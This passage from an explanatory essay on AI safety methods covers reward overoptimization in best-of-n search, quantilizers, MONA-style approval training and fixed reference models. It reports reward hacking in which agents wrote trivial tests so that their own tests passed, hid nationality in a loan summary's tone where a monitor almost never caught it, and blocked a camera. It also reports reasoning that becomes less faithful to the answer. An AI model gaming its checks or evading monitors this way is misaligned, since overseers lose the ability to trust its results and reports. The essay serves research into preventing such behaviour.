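As n grows, nearly all the weight moves towards u = 1, so the result increasingly depends on the answers that the flawed score ranks highest. If those answers are bad, more searching produces worse results. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is bounded, its average either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once, for example by rising and then falling.

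They tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, written by a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The flawed score matched the true one except among the top-scoring answers, where the order was reversed. If the reversal affects the top 5%, a single answer has a 5% chance of being in that group, while the highest-scoring of 50 answers has a 92% chance. With 50 answers, a more cautious selection method raised the true score by about 10%. A second test used small scoring models trained on the preferences of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some of these runs, too, quality rose and then fell.

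The simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. Another, soft best-of-n, draws n attempts and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/T), so a larger T makes the choice depend less on small differences in score. A third, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of attempts and keeps the best. For evenly spread scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score, so it approximates the best policy under a KL penalty without training.

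To find the right setting, Khalaf and colleagues need a sample of answers that each have both a flawed score and a true score. A reliable but expensive judge could provide the true scores once, and the system could use the flawed scores after that. This works for tasks that someone can judge well, but plans whose harm nobody would recognise have no true score to calibrate against. The average score can also be good even when a rare answer is disastrous.

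### Choosing a whole plan at once

A quantilizer can choose among complete plans instead of individual tokens or actions. For example, it could have a model that imitates people write 1,000 sales scripts, then choose one at random from the best ten. No script would be more than about 100 times as likely to come out of this process as it was to come from the model alone, however many steps it contained. Because the system selects only once, it can't gradually assemble a script that people would almost never write.

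The system has to rank the plans before carrying one out, so it needs good predictions of their results. It also has to follow the chosen plan, because if it revises the plan and selects again every hour, the limits multiply as before. A contingency plan could allow for some surprises, but few people write down everything they would do during a two-year project, so there is little human data to imitate.

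Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent came fairly close to this approach by choosing complete sets of orders, but it chose a new set every turn and didn't have a quantilizer's cap. There seems to be no published test of it with language models on long real-world tasks.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection to limits of this kind, which is that distance from an initial policy doesn't directly measure how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. It also points out that a quantilizer's cutoff and starting distribution are hard to choose.

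### Rewarding foresight instead of results

MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, limits what the agent learns from and leaves its distance from people unrestricted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. An agent can therefore learn a strategy that works even if no one understands why. MONA instead trains each step to maximise

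immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be in future. The overseer gives it without seeing what the step actually leads to, and later rewards don't count. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, one of the method's developers, explained that the immediate reward is often zero for intermediate steps, because they haven't achieved anything yet.

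The agent can still make long plans, but training encourages only those whose steps look useful to the overseer at the time. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks that an agent could cheat at by combining several steps. The first two used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple game on a grid.

| Task | Multi-step trick | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
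|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but trivial tests | Passed its own tests but did badly on better ones | Scored lower on its own tests but higher on better ones |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary's tone | Scored higher than is possible without using nationality | Scored about as high as is possible without using nationality |
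| Push one box into a hole, watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Learned the trick | Did the task as intended |

In the loan task, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality but almost never caught the agent. The agent summarised a Welsh teacher's application favourably but questioned the same finances in an otherwise identical application from an English teacher. MONA prevented this even though nobody had detected it, which is its main advantage over correcting bad behaviour after finding it.

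The result depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the agent again hid nationality in its tone. They describe a range of possible overseers, from one who approves only steps that would help with their own plan to one who watches the entire attempt and rewards the result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Prediction markets fall between the two, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality might correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why.

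*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with approval from a learned model. In the original project's data, a neural-network agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training, but with MONA it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The best agent with learned approval also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might make the intended behaviour more common. It might also lead to cheating, since an agent that seldom finishes the task has had little chance to discover how to cheat.

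MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers, so steps have to be small enough for people to judge. Critics of short-sighted training also doubt that it prevents manipulation. To approve the first paragraph of a persuasive novel, an overseer may have to imagine the rest, and could be persuaded by what they imagine. Defenders reply that a small error in rewarding results can often favour a catastrophe, but a small error in approval seldom does, because people would have to approve of the steps towards it in advance. That seems right for plans people can follow, but approval offers little protection against an agent that is good at making bad steps sound sensible.

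MONA also applies to training, so it doesn't cover the whole system alone. If developers put a MONA-trained model inside a search that keeps whichever attempt gets the best result, they bring back selection by outcome at run time. The search would need the same rule, with people using their own foresight to approve plans before the system carries them out.

### Measuring from the original model

Developers who retrain a model on its own best outputs could measure every new version against the original human-trained model. This would prevent the drift that can build up when each version is measured only against the one before it.

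Measuring how far a system departs from human behaviour takes little compute, but limiting that distance could greatly reduce capability. An old reference model may give low probabilities to a new tool's commands or to recent facts, so the limit would penalise harmless changes along with dangerous ones. Developers could update the reference model with new human demonstrations, but would have to keep model-written text out of them.

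Diplodocus, the expert-level Diplomacy agent, is the clearest example of long self-play succeeding with a fixed human reference. In language models, *Scaling Up RL* replaced the reference when progress stalled, which suggests that a fixed one can become an obstacle. A fixed reference restricts only the policy, so the system would still need a separate limit on selection.

### Would a safe limit exclude superhuman work?

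The main objection to anchoring a whole system to human behaviour is that distance measures how unusual a plan is, not how good it is. If people would choose a certain plan once in a billion attempts, a policy that always chooses it is 20.7 nats away from them, whether the plan would cure a disease or cause one. Tuning the limit can't remove this problem, because a limit that reliably excludes the harmful plan also excludes an equally unusual beneficial one.

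MONA gives up some of the same work. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA, because the overseer wouldn't have approved of it. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

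However, superhuman results don't always need incomprehensible plans. A system can do ordinary work faster and on a larger scale than people. It can also reach an ordinary goal by unusual means and then explain them. People can often recognise a good result they couldn't have produced. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each step, MONA does at least as well as that expert and can do better.

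Arbital's *Approval directed agents* notes that an approval-directed agent's decisions can be no better than the weaker of the agent and the overseer. But the overseer can spend far longer on a decision than would be practical for someone making it unaided. The overseer's judgement might also improve along with the agent if other models help, as in iterated amplification.

Checking works best in formal mathematics, where a system can also try very strange steps without affecting the outside world. There seems little reason to keep such a system very close to human behaviour, as long as it has no other way to act and people check the theorem's statement.

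Checking results works much less well when nobody can inspect the whole output. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* gives the examples of finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and warns that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Results can also arrive too late. A new pesticide might pass every trial and still damage the soil ten years later, which a check on crop yields would not reveal.

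A model's written reasoning may not fill the gap. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*). They cut the reasoning short to see whether the model's answer changed, and asked another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Over training, the reasoning came to affect the answer less on 19 kinds of puzzle, and the other model became less able to work out the answer from it on 17.

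The reasoning did reliably improve on both measures for puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, perhaps because the model couldn't solve them without it. Yu and colleagues also found that an extra reward for useful, checkable reasoning improved both measures without lowering accuracy. Making work easier to check may therefore reduce capability less than keeping it close to what people would do. But the puzzles had known answers, and passing this test doesn't show that a plan is safe. When an action is irreversible and nobody can check its results in time, developers would still have to choose between a plan people understand and one that might work better.
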